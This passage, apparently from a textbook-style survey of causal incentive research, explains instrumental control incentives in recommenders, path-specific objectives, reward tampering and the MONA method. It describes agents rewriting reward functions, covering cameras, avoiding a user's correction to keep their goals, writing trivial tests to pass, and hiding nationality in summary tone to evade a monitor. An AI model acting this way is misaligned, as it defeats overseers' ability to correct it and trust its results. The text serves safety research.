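The recommender can reach only two of the four cells, because apolitical posts leave the user's opinion unmoved and political posts polarise it. Political posts are optimal because they get 6 clicks instead of 4. Let $d$ be the apolitical posts. If the user sees political posts but her opinion stays as it would be under $d$, she clicks 3 times instead of 6, so there is an ICI on opinion. There is also an ICI on clicks, because holding them at their value under $d$ gives 4 instead of 6.

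Opinion has no value of control in this example. A recommender that could set the user's opinion directly would still get at most 6 clicks, because its posts already produce the opinion it would choose. Value of control can therefore miss influence the agent already exerts, as well as include influence it could never have.

An ICI also requires the inequality to hold for every optimal policy. If apolitical posts earned 6 clicks whatever the user's opinion, showing them would be optimal too, and under that policy the effect of political posts on opinions would not affect clicks. There would then be no ICI on opinion, although a recommender that happened to choose the political posts would still polarise its users in order to get clicks.

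Carey extends the definition to sets of variables. Suppose political posts make the user both angry and afraid, and either emotion alone is enough to produce the 3 extra clicks. If we hold only her anger at its apolitical level, she is still afraid and clicks 6 times, and the same happens if we hold only her fear. Neither emotion has an ICI by itself, but the two together do, because holding both reduces the clicks to 3. Checking the variables one at a time would therefore lead us to conclude, wrongly, that the recommender had no reason to upset its users.

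### Why a directed path is enough

As stated in section one, a diagram permits an ICI on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. Everitt and colleagues prove this in a few lines in *Agent Incentives*.

Suppose there is no such path. Then either the decision has no directed path to $X$, or $X$ has none to any utility node, since otherwise we could join the two paths together. If the decision cannot reach $X$, then $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$ for all exogenous values $\varepsilon$, so replacing $X$ with $X_d$ changes nothing. If $X$ cannot reach utility, it makes no difference what value we give it. Either way,

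$\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$,

and so the two expectations in the definition are equal, whatever the policy. There is no ICI on $X$ in any model with this diagram.

For the converse, take any diagram with such a path. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the agent chooses 1 and gets 1. If we give $X$ the value it would have had under the decision 0, every variable after $X$ on the path copies that 0 and utility falls to 0. This model therefore has an ICI on $X$.

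Nonrequisite observations do not affect this criterion, unlike the criteria for response incentives and value of control. The diagram has no cycles, so a path that starts at the decision cannot return to it.

### Scoring clicks as if opinions had not moved

Posts influence a user's opinions, which influence clicks. A designer can do little about the first link in this path, short of not showing posts, but the second depends on what she rewards. Carey and colleagues proposed rewarding the system for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions. The path through the user's later opinions then no longer reaches the utility node, so the system has no incentive to change them.

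This works only if the predictions leave out the effect of the changed opinions. Suppose the designer trains the prediction model on records of users who have been reading political posts for months. These users are already polarized, so the model predicts 6 clicks for political posts, and a recommender that maximizes predicted clicks keeps showing those posts. Carey and colleagues suggest training the model on data in which each user saw only one post, or assuming that a user's response to one post doesn't depend on the others.

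Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this repair into a general method. The designer picks a default decision $\bar d$ and decides which causal paths should count towards the agent's score. A path-specific objective then credits a decision only with the effects that it has along those paths, compared with the default. In our example, we leave out the path through opinion and use apolitical posts as the default. The score of a decision $d$, up to a constant, is

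$\mathbb{E}[U_{d,\,O_{\bar d}}]$,

the clicks from showing $d$ to a user whose opinion is what it would have been under $\bar d$. Apolitical posts score 4 and political posts score 3, so the repaired recommender shows apolitical posts. It gets 4 actual clicks where the original got 6. A designer should expect a loss like this, because the method is meant for cases where the reward leaves out something she cares about.

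The opinion in this formula doesn't depend on $d$, so the diagram for the repaired objective has no directed path from the decision to the opinion that enters the score. By the ICI criterion, the agent has no incentive to control that opinion, whatever the functions are. With several rounds of posts, Farquhar and colleagues also have to remove indirect paths. They split the state of the environment into a part the agent should not use as a means and a part it may use, such as the user's loyalty to the platform. They remove the arrows from the agent's actions to the user's later opinions and from her loyalty to her later opinions, because otherwise the agent could still gain by changing her opinions through her loyalty.

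The proof holds for any default, but some defaults are useless. If we took political posts as the default, the formula would fix the user's opinion at polarised. Political posts would then score 6 and apolitical posts 4. The repaired recommender would have no incentive to change opinions, but it would still choose the same posts as the original.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the opinions that go into the score. The most principled is to simulate how opinions would develop under a policy the designer trusts. If she cannot do that, she can use a rule for how opinions usually change, or freeze them at their present value. The chosen opinions must not depend on anything downstream of the agent's decision, since this would restore the incentive to change users' opinions.

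An agent with a path-specific objective can still respond to a variable it has no incentive to influence. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent does so. The agent with the path-specific objective evaluates its options as if the person will stay where he is, so it takes the long way. If he is already in the river, it takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues then scored both agents with a corrected reward, not used in training, that subtracts 11 for pushing him in. The ordinary agent gets −1 and the path-specific agent gets 1. When the path-specific agent acts at random a tenth of the time, and so occasionally pushes the man in by accident, it averages 0.9.

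### When opinions can safely be left out of the score

Suppose the political posts get funnier and earn 5 clicks by themselves instead of 3. The repaired recommender scores them at 5 and the apolitical posts at 4, so it shows the political posts. Users become polarised as before, now as a side effect of seeing funny posts, and the platform gets 8 clicks. The recommender still has no ICI on opinion, because it would make the same choice and receive the same score if political posts had no effect on anyone's views. Impact measures are a different kind of remedy, which penalises the change in opinion itself, whatever the reason for it.

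Whether the repair makes a system safe therefore depends on what happens to opinions when nobody is trying to change them. Farquhar and colleagues intend their method for variables they call delicate, meaning both subtle and manipulable. A variable is subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for it. There may be no acceptable ranking of its values, as with political views, or the designers may not trust themselves to write the ranking down. The law may also forbid rewarding it, since an agent that deliberately moved a market price might be guilty of market manipulation. A variable is manipulable if deliberate action can easily cause a bad outcome.

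For the method to be safe, the variable must also be stable, meaning that actions with some other purpose are unlikely to harm it. They illustrate this with a puzzle box that comes apart easily under pressure in the right places but survives being fumbled with or even used as a mallet. They also compare stability to software safety features, such as making a programmer type out a command to delete her files, which prevents accidents but would not stop an intruder. Path-specific objectives suit systems that are protected against accidents but not against intruders.

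To show that a variable is unstable, one only has to find ordinary behaviour that damages it, as with the funny political posts. Proving stability is much harder. Farquhar and colleagues say stability is an empirical matter and a matter of degree. They think it is more plausible for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many sides, and for parts of a system that can be isolated. But they acknowledge that the content a given user finds most interesting may happen to be the content that radicalises her, in which case a recommender designed only to interest her will radicalise her too.

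Carey and colleagues also warn about proxies. If the posts that improve a user's mood also polarise her, an incentive to improve her mood can lead the recommender to make the same choices as an incentive to polarise her. Removing only the incentive to change her opinions would then have little effect on what it recommends.

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. Neural networks recommend articles on ten topics to ten types of user, and receive a reward for each click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often. The simulation also assumes that users become more interested in the topics they see. Every ten steps, the training procedure replaces the worst networks with copies of the best. To apply their method, Farquhar and colleagues ranked the networks by the clicks they would have received if the recommendations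 had not affected users' preferences.

Over 100 runs, the repair slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy. It had no appreciable effect on loyalty, which the researchers considered legitimate to build. Preferences still drifted because users in this simulation always come to like what they see, so even random recommendations changed them somewhat. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it keeps showing a user the same topics. Krueger and colleagues had tried a different remedy, moving the networks between groups of users so that a network would not benefit from changes it had made. In the 2022 comparison, this slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommendations more accurate.

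These results show that a recommender that is good at its job can change people's tastes as a side effect, even when it has no incentive to change them. They don't show how stable real preferences are, because the designers of the simulation chose how its users would react.

### Estimating clicks that nobody can observe

To train the repaired recommender, the designer has to know how often users would click on political posts if those posts had not changed their opinions. The designer cannot observe this directly, because the posts may already have changed the opinions of the users who see them.

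For a single round of posts, she may still be able to work out the average. If the exogenous variables are independent of one another, as this framework assumes, and she can measure opinions, then the average is

$\sum_o \mathbb{E}[U \mid D = \text{political}, O = o]\,\Pr(O = o \mid D = \text{apolitical})$.

That is, she finds out how users with each opinion respond to political posts, and weights their responses by how common each opinion is among users who see apolitical posts. This requires some users to see political posts without becoming polarised. In our example no users do, so she would have to learn the figure of 3 clicks another way.

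The objective is harder to calculate when the recommender chooses posts over several rounds. Suppose the first posts change a user's loyalty, and her loyalty affects both her later clicks and her later opinions. The objective should count the effect on clicks but not the one that runs through opinions. Calculating it requires knowing, for the same user, both the loyalty that the actual posts would produce and the loyalty that the default posts would produce. No experiment can reveal how these two quantities are related, because each user sees only one sequence of posts. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that experiments cannot identify path-specific effects with this structure. One can calculate these effects in a simulator, which can run the same user twice, or by making further assumptions about how the two quantities are related.

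Carey points to one set of assumptions that might work in practice. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, start from a platform's existing records of the lists of items each user saw and the items she chose. They assume they know how a user with given preferences chooses from a list. The probability that she picks an item rises with how common it is in the list and, exponentially, with how well it matches her preferences. They then train a neural network to infer her current preferences from her history, rewarding it for preferences that make her next choice likely. To predict the effects of a new recommender, they take a list it proposes, simulate the user's choice, add both to her history, and repeat.

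To use the prediction, Carroll and colleagues compare it with changes in preferences that they are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts. They don't try to define which changes are bad. In one safe shift, preferences stay as they were. Another is the change that would happen under a recommender that shows random items, a rough substitute for having no recommender. They measure how far a recommender departs from a safe shift by calculating how much the user would have valued the items she chose if she had the preferences from that shift. In our example, this is similar to scoring political posts at 3 clicks instead of 6.

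Their penalized objective adds these two hypothetical scores to actual engagement. This is a weaker fix than a path-specific objective because actual engagement still counts. The path from posts through preferences to the objective therefore remains, and the criterion still permits an ICI on preferences. In our example, with equal weights and assuming that random posts would not change the user's opinion, political posts score $6 + 3 + 3 = 12$ and apolitical posts score $4 + 4 + 4 = 12$, so the penalty only just cancels the advantage of polarising her.

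Carroll and colleagues tested the approach on simulated users, since nobody can check an estimate of a real person's preferences against the truth. The users started with similar preferences, and their choices became more predictable if those preferences moved towards certain other values. A recommender could therefore increase engagement by shifting users' preferences towards those values. The table shows results for recommenders trained and evaluated on the simulated users themselves. Short-term recommenders maximize the immediate score, while long-term ones use reinforcement learning to maximize the total over time.

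| Recommender | Actual engagement | Engagement under initial preferences | Engagement under preferences from random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, by recommending items that users would not have valued at all before it changed their preferences. The short-term recommender also shifted preferences, though less, which is evidence against the simpler remedy of not letting a recommender plan ahead. With the penalty, the long-term recommender chose items that suited users' original preferences well, but its engagement fell by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though a company that depends on engagement might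 disagree.

The penalty was expected to improve the last two columns, since they are part of what the penalized recommenders maximize. In a harder test, of whether the method still works without access to the true users, Carroll and colleagues trained long-term recommenders on their learned model of the users and evaluated them on the true ones. Engagement under initial preferences rose from −1.24 without the penalty to 5.61 with it, and actual engagement fell from 6.40 to 5.48. The learned model also ranked the recommenders correctly, but it overestimated how well the worst of them did. For the unpenalized long-term recommender in the table, it estimated engagement under initial preferences at 1.28, but the true figure was −0.08. These results suggest that a platform could use the method to choose between recommenders, but should be wary of a favorable estimate for a single one.

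The authors acknowledge that real preferences probably change in more complicated ways, and that they designed the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from manipulating users. The assumption about how users choose also matters, but their preference estimates held up when they deliberately made this assumption somewhat wrong. Errors in it also made the predictions of users' choices worse, which a platform could detect in real data.

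### A principal who wants opinions left alone

Under the incentive test, the agent's ICIs must fall only on variables that its principal values. Suppose the principal wants clicks but also wants her users' opinions left alone. We can model this with a utility equal to the number of clicks, minus 5 if the user becomes polarised. She gets 4 from apolitical posts and $6 - 5 = 1$ from political posts, so she would want the system to show apolitical posts, but the original recommender shows political ones.

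The recommender nevertheless passes the test. Its ICIs are on opinion and clicks, which are both direct inputs to the principal's utility, so they count as valued under the strict reading and therefore under the loose one. The test allows an agent to steer anything its principal values, but this principal cares about opinions because she doesn't want the recommender to steer them.

We could instead make her utility depend on clicks alone. The original recommender then fails under the strict reading, because it has an ICI on opinion and opinion is not a direct input to her utility. It still passes under the loose reading, because opinion influences clicks. So the recommender fails the test only if we use the strict reading and leave her concern about opinions out of her utility.

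The repaired recommender has an ICI only on hypothetical clicks. If we treat these as the clicks the principal values, the recommender passes the criterion under both readings, however we write her utility. It also passes when the political posts are funny enough to earn 5 clicks by themselves. In that case it shows them, and a principal who loses 5 from polarisation gets $8 - 5 = 3$, whereas apolitical posts would have given her 4.

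She would do better to add a list of variables on which the agent must not have an ICI, like the list of forbidden responses in the previous section. If opinion is on the list, the original recommender fails and the repaired one passes. The list would have to cover sets of variables as well as single ones, or a recommender that made its users both angry and afraid could pass. The list would not help with the funny political posts, because the recommender that shows them has no incentive to polarise anybody.

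## An agent that can alter how it is scored

The recommender in the previous section could raise its score by changing its users. Some agents can also alter the process that computes the score. A reinforcement learning agent takes a series of actions and tries to maximize the sum of its rewards. These usually come from a program, the reward function, which takes in information about the world and returns a number. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to work out when an agent has an incentive to interfere with this process and which designs remove that incentive.

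### The function and its inputs

An agent can tamper with its reward function by changing the program that computes the reward, or by influencing the feedback that people use to train and correct that program. It can also leave the program unchanged and feed it false inputs. A real example of tampering with the reward function dates from 1954, when experimenters placed electrodes in the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats could stimulate themselves by pressing a button, and some forgot to eat and sleep. In a hypothetical example of tampering with the inputs, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

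Suppose a robot's job is to bring diamonds to a goal area. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, $A_t$ the robot's action and $\Theta^R_t$ the reward function then in force. The reward is

$R_t = R(S_t; \Theta^R_t)$.

The designer wants the robot to earn reward by moving diamonds, along the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$. If the robot can also change the program, the diagram contains a second path, $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$. The arrow from $A_1$ to $\Theta^R_2$ therefore permits an ICI on the reward function.

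To model input tampering, we let the reward function take an observation as input instead of the true state. The observation is $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$, where $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the observation relates to the facts that matter for the task. Sticking a picture over the robot's camera, for example, would change $\Theta^O_t$. If the robot can do this itself, the diagram contains the path $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$, whose first arrow permits an ICI on the state of the camera.

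The arrows don't show which influences count as tampering. A robot changes what its camera records whenever it turns its head, but nobody would call that tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering relative to the conditions under which the user expects the reward process to work. They also distinguish it from gaming a badly written reward function. If the program counts glass as diamonds, a robot can exploit the error by collecting glass, without altering the program or the camera. None of the repairs below would prevent this.

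### Judging plans by the present function

Suppose the robot acts twice. Each time, it can either deliver one diamond to the goal area, which starts empty, or rewrite its reward function. It receives a reward after each action. The original function gives a reward of 1 for each diamond in the goal area at that point. The rewritten function gives a reward of 10 regardless of how many diamonds are there.

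| Plan | Rewards received | Rewards according to the original function |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver, deliver | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Deliver, rewrite | 1 + 10 = 11 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Rewrite, deliver | 10 + 10 = 20 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Rewrite, rewrite | 10 + 10 = 20 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

An ordinary agent maximizes the rewards it will receive, so it first rewrites its reward function. Suppose it then delivers a diamond and receives rewards of 10 and 10. The function it would have had without the rewriting would have given rewards of 0 and 1, so the agent has an ICI on the function. It has no ICI on the diamonds, although the diagram permits one, because the rewritten function gives the same reward however many diamonds the agent delivers.

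The proposed repair is current-reward-function optimization. Everitt and colleagues trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who met the problem while designing agents that could change any part of their own code. At each step $k$, the agent predicts what will happen under each plan and evaluates the prediction with the function it has now. Its objective changes from

$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta^R_t)$ to $\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta^R_k)$.

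The repaired robot maximizes the last column of the table, so it delivers a diamond. At the second step it consults the function again, which is still the original, and delivers another diamond because that scores 2 and rewriting scores only 1. The robot could still rewrite its function, but there is no longer an arrow from the rewritten function to the reward. The reward now depends on the function that was in place before the robot chose, and no action can influence that function.

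### When the user corrects the function

Reward functions also change for good reasons, such as a user correcting a mistake. A robot that judges every plan by its current reward function may then undo its own work. It might spend the morning carrying rocks to the goal area and, after a correction, spend the afternoon clearing them away to make room for diamonds. This behaviour is time-inconsistent, and how the agent responds to the inconsistency depends on whether it takes future changes to its reward function into account.

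We can see the difference by giving the robot a faulty function that scores a rock as 1 and a diamond as 0. In the first step, the robot either walks past its user, who will correct the function, or takes a detour that lowers its score by 0.2. In the second step, it delivers a rock or a diamond.

A robot that accounts for time-inconsistency predicts that, if the user corrects it, it will deliver a diamond, which is worth nothing under its current reward function. It takes the detour to avoid the user, because it can then deliver a rock for a total reward of $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. The robot has an ICI on its reward function along the path $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, where $R_3$ is the later reward as judged by the first function. This is a small version of Steve Omohundro's argument that agents will want to preserve their goals.

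A robot that ignores time-inconsistency plans as if it will always act on its current reward function. It expects to deliver a rock either way, so it scores walking past the user at 1 and the detour at 0.8. It walks past, the user corrects the function, and the robot delivers a diamond. Its planning diagram has no path from the later function to the reward, so it has no ICI on that function. Everitt and colleagues derive the same contrast in a gridworld, a simulated environment made of square cells. The ordinary agent changes its reward function so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then collects both. The agent that plans for changes to its reward function avoids the user and gathers rocks, while the one that ignores them gathers diamonds as intended.

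Neither design is better for every purpose, because an agent that guards its function protects it from both accidents and corrections. A designer may also get one of them unintentionally. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some versions of SARSA, a standard algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may naturally take time-inconsistency into account, while Q-learning, which learns as if the next action will be the best one available, may naturally ignore it.

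The robot's delivery of the diamond also depended on where its user happened to stand. If the direct route had bypassed the user and reaching him had lowered its reward by 0.2, the robot would have gone straight to the rock. It neither avoids correction nor seeks it. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues describe this as a lack of incentive to learn.

An alternative is to have the agent maximize the reward function the user intends, which it cannot observe, and treat the user's feedback as evidence about it. A robot designed this way has reason to visit the user early. Another version uses the reward function the user would have arrived at if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy, much as path-specific objectives use the opinion a user would have held under a default. Under suitable assumptions, either agent's only possible incentive to influence the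 feedback is to make it more informative. This incentive is mostly desirable, but it could lead the agent to interrogate the user by force. An agent that relies on inference also needs a correct model of how people's feedback relates to their wishes, because with a wrong model it may dismiss a correction it should accept.

All of these guarantees depend on certain arrows being absent from the causal diagram. The guarantee for the agent that ignores time-inconsistency assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read its reward function, the agent might have reason to change it to convince them that it would cooperate. Everitt and colleagues think such assumptions will often fail to hold completely, but that knowing which ones to check is still useful.

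### Covering the camera

Judging plans by the present function doesn't prevent input tampering. Suppose the robot in the first example could stick a picture of five diamonds over its camera, which is the function's only source of information. The original function would count five diamonds after each step, for a total of 10. The repaired robot would prefer this to delivering two diamonds for a total of 3. It might leave the camera uncovered if it needed it to navigate, but a second camera would remove that reason.

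Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on what the agent believes about the world instead of on what it observes. A robot that has covered its camera can remember doing so, so it need not believe that the picture shows real diamonds. For this to work, the reward function has to interpret the robot's beliefs correctly, and the observations must sometimes reveal how the task is going. The robot's model of the world also changes as it learns, so the designer must also choose whether the robot should care about preserving its model. An agent that evaluates plans with its current reward function and current model, and ignores later changes to both, has no incentive to tamper with either.

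In principle, a reward function based on the robot's whole history of actions and observations could also solve the problem, by rewarding only the right course of action. But a designer who could write down that course of action could program the robot to follow it without using rewards.

### Rewarding one step at a time

A more recent method leaves the reward function unchanged and limits how far ahead the agent is trained to optimize. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designer would not want. It focuses on multi-step hacks, because an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one and people may not understand the whole plan.

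In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ to maximize

$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$,

its immediate reward plus the later rewards it expects, which the factor $\gamma$ may discount. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, replaces this with

$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$.

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but only through actions whose benefit the overseer can foresee.

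Farquhar and colleagues use the ICI criterion to prove how MONA changes the agent's incentives. In the diagram for ordinary training, paths run from the action through every later state to every later reward. In the diagram for MONA, later rewards are no longer utility nodes, so the agent can have ICIs only on the immediate result of the action, the immediate reward and the approval. The agent may therefore still have reason to mislead the overseer about an action, and MONA does not prevent hacks that increase reward within a single step.

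Our diamond robot illustrates that limit. Its rewritten function gives a reward of 10 immediately, while delivering a diamond gives 1, so a MONA robot would still rewrite the function unless the overseer's approval favoured delivery by more than 9. If the new function took effect one step later, rewriting would give no immediate reward, and the MONA robot would deliver the diamond, provided the overseer didn't prefer rewriting.

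Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same supervision for both methods. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. A separate model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests and wrong programs that passed them. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, so a program that returned its input unchanged would pass. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on good tests that neither agent had seen. The result held over ten runs of each method, although the researchers had first told the model that it was a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

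In the second environment, the agent summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The ordinary agent scored higher because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which the monitor rarely penalized. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 and the same change made no difference to it, so only the ordinary agent responded to nationality in the sense used in the section on grades.

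The third environment, Camera Dropbox, comes closest to the diagrams above. An agent on a small grid, usually four cells by four, earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designer wants only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects one going in. The ordinary agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole, while the MONA agent pushed in one. When allowed to plan further ahead, the agent blocked the camera more often. When MONA training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent learned to stop blocking it.

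The method stops working if the approval depends on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers tried replacing the overseer's judgement with the result a frozen model achieved when it completed the task from the agent's summary. The agent soon learned to convey nationality to the frozen model. An overseer who rewards good outcomes restores the path through later events that MONA was supposed to remove.

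A MONA agent won't learn good plans that its overseer cannot recognize. For example, when the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, top players at first thought it was a blunder and later thought it was brilliant. A human overseer probably wouldn't have approved it in advance. But a MONA agent can do more than copy people. If the approval equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after the action, the agent earns at least as much as the expert, because it picks the best action on the assumption that the expert will take over afterwards. Still, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, for which they thought better monitoring would be enough.

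The results so far also leave open how to obtain the approval. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers computed it from a policy that already did the task correctly, sometimes with added noise. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent follow-up, tried approval learned by a model. Heath first confirmed from the published reference data that the agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA with ideal approval. The best learned overseer also produced no hacking, but its agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. Heath attributes the low rate to too little optimization. These were small pilot runs, and an agent that rarely completes the task gives little evidence about what a competent one would do.

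Trained models differ in how readily they reward hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that this behaviour was harder to produce in the Qwen 3 models by reinforcement learning than the researchers expected, while the GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily after fine-tuning.

### A clear failure of the incentive test

Suppose the robot's principal cares only about how many diamonds reach the goal area. In the first example, with the second action fixed, the ordinary robot has ICIs on the reward function and on the rewards. The function has no path to the number of diamonds delivered, so the robot fails the incentive test on both the strict and the loose reading. It would still fail if we treated a reward node as the quantity it scores, as section one suggested, because it would still have an ICI on the function. The repaired robot passes because it has ICIs only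 on the diamonds and on the score that the original function gives them.

Both verdicts are right, and the test handles this kind of case best. The recommender changed opinions that its principal cared about, but a rewritten reward function matters only because it changes the agent's own score. The principal can see that the agent is working on the wrong thing without knowing the size or direction of the effect.

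The loose reading becomes less reliable once the robot's later actions depend on the function in force. The robot took a detour around its user because a corrected function would have changed its next delivery, so there is a path from the function through that delivery to the principal's utility. Under the loose reading, that path makes the function something she values, and the ICI on it is acceptable even though the robot is protecting a mistake. Under the strict reading, the robot fails because the function is not a direct input to her utility. The loose reading had seemed more sensible in the case of the lecturer who raised attendance.

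An agent trained with MONA may also fail the strict reading. If an action can change the overseer's opinion without improving anything the principal values, that opinion belongs in the diagram as a separate node between the action and the approval. The diagram then permits an ICI on the opinion, and the agent fails if that incentive is present. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their agent, which can still gain by making a bad action look good.

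## What an arsonist intends and what he merely causes

An agent's decision can change its utility through a variable that has nothing to do with why it acts. *The Reasons that Agents Act* illustrates this with Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to Bob, he expects a penalty worth 4, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage is then worth 10 − 4 = 6 to him and leaving it alone is worth 0, so he burns it.

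### Purposes and costs

There is an ICI on the payout, because burning the garage would be worth −4 without it instead of 6. There is also an ICI on the penalty, because burning the garage would be worth 10 without it. But nobody would say that Bob burned his garage in order to be punished.

As a first approximation, Ward and colleagues say that an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that action at least as good as the one the agent chose. If the payout were certain either way, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10 to Bob, more than the 6 he gets from burning it, so he intends the payout. Leaving it alone would be worth −4 if the penalty were certain either way, and 0 if the loss of the car were. Bob would still prefer to burn the garage in both cases, so he intends neither the penalty nor the loss of the car.

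| Effect of the fire | Refraining, if the effect happens anyway | Burning, if the effect does not happen | Does Bob intend it? | ICI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payout | 10 | −4 | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty | −4 | 10 | No | Yes |
| Loss of Alice's car | 0 | 6 | No | No |

Bob intends an effect if the second column is at least 6, the value of what he actually did. There is an ICI if the third column is not 6. Intent is therefore the finer notion here, because it distinguishes the effects Bob acts to bring about from those he tolerates.

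### Trolleys and the first causal definitions

In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) used influence diagrams to explain how people judge the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can switch it to a side track where it will kill one. In a variant, the side track loops back to the main track, and the trolley stops only because it hits the one person. People find throwing the switch less acceptable in the loop case, although the same number of people die.

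The method starts with the best foreseen outcome, which is the complete course of events with the highest product of utility and probability under the optimal policy. The next step is to find a smallest set of nodes whose removal from the diagram would change that policy. The agent intends the values that those nodes take in the best foreseen outcome. In the basic trolley case, removing the nodes for the person on the side track doesn't change the policy, so the agent doesn't intend to hit him. In the loop case, the agent needs the collision to stop the trolley, so it intends the collision. It still doesn't intend the death, because the trolley would stop even if the person survived.

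Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues then asked 100 people about 11 versions of the basic case, varying how many people stood on each track and whether one of them was the agent's brother. In every version, participants were more likely to think that the agent acted to save the people on the main track than to kill those on the other. A model that combined this account of intention with guesses about the agent's desires produced predictions that correlated with the answers at 0.97 with five free parameters and 0.95 with three. This is good evidence that people draw the distinction, but the experiment did not include the loop case, for which the researchers relied on earlier findings.

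In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) adapted the account to structural causal models. They set variables to the values the agent's action would have produced, rather than deleting nodes, and asked whether another action would then be at least as good.

The modeller can also choose a reference set of actions to compare with. Suppose a man can take a job that impresses his girlfriend, take one that pleases his parents, or stay unemployed. Both jobs pay the same salary. He values the salary at 5, impressing his girlfriend at 3 and pleasing his parents at 2, and working lowers his total by 1. He takes the first job, worth 7 in total. Compared with unemployment, he intends both to earn the salary and to impress his girlfriend, because being unemployed with only one of these guaranteed would give him 5 or 3, which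 is less than 7. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have earned the salary anyway.

Whether an agent intends an outcome also depends on the choice of variables. If a model of the loop case uses a single variable for the collision and the death, the agent does intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this model is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine the trolley hitting a person without killing him.

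### Several reasons and random settings

The first approximation fails when an agent has several reasons. Suppose Bob has two insurance policies, each worth 5. If just one payout were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would be worth 5, which is still less than the 6 he gets from burning it. By this test he intends neither payout, although they are his only reasons for the fire. The second version of the definition therefore allows sets of outcomes. If both payouts were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, so Bob intends both. The set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set within it would be enough. Otherwise we could add the loss of Alice's car and count that as intended too.

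The minimality rule can also exclude something that the agent plainly wanted. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit Sander Beckers with an example in which a student studies to get good grades, which lead to a job. Studying lowers the student's utility by 1, and the grades and the job each add 10, for a total of 19. If the student didn't study, a guaranteed job alone would give a utility of 10, but guaranteed grades would also lead to the job and give 20. Guaranteeing the grades is therefore enough to make not studying better than studying, so by the definition the student doesn't intend to get the job. The result changes if the grades are valuable only for the sense of accomplishment they produce and the model has a separate variable for it. Guaranteeing both accomplishment and the job is then enough, but guaranteeing either alone is not, so the student intends both. The definition by Ward and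 colleagues keeps the minimality rule, so it has the same problem.

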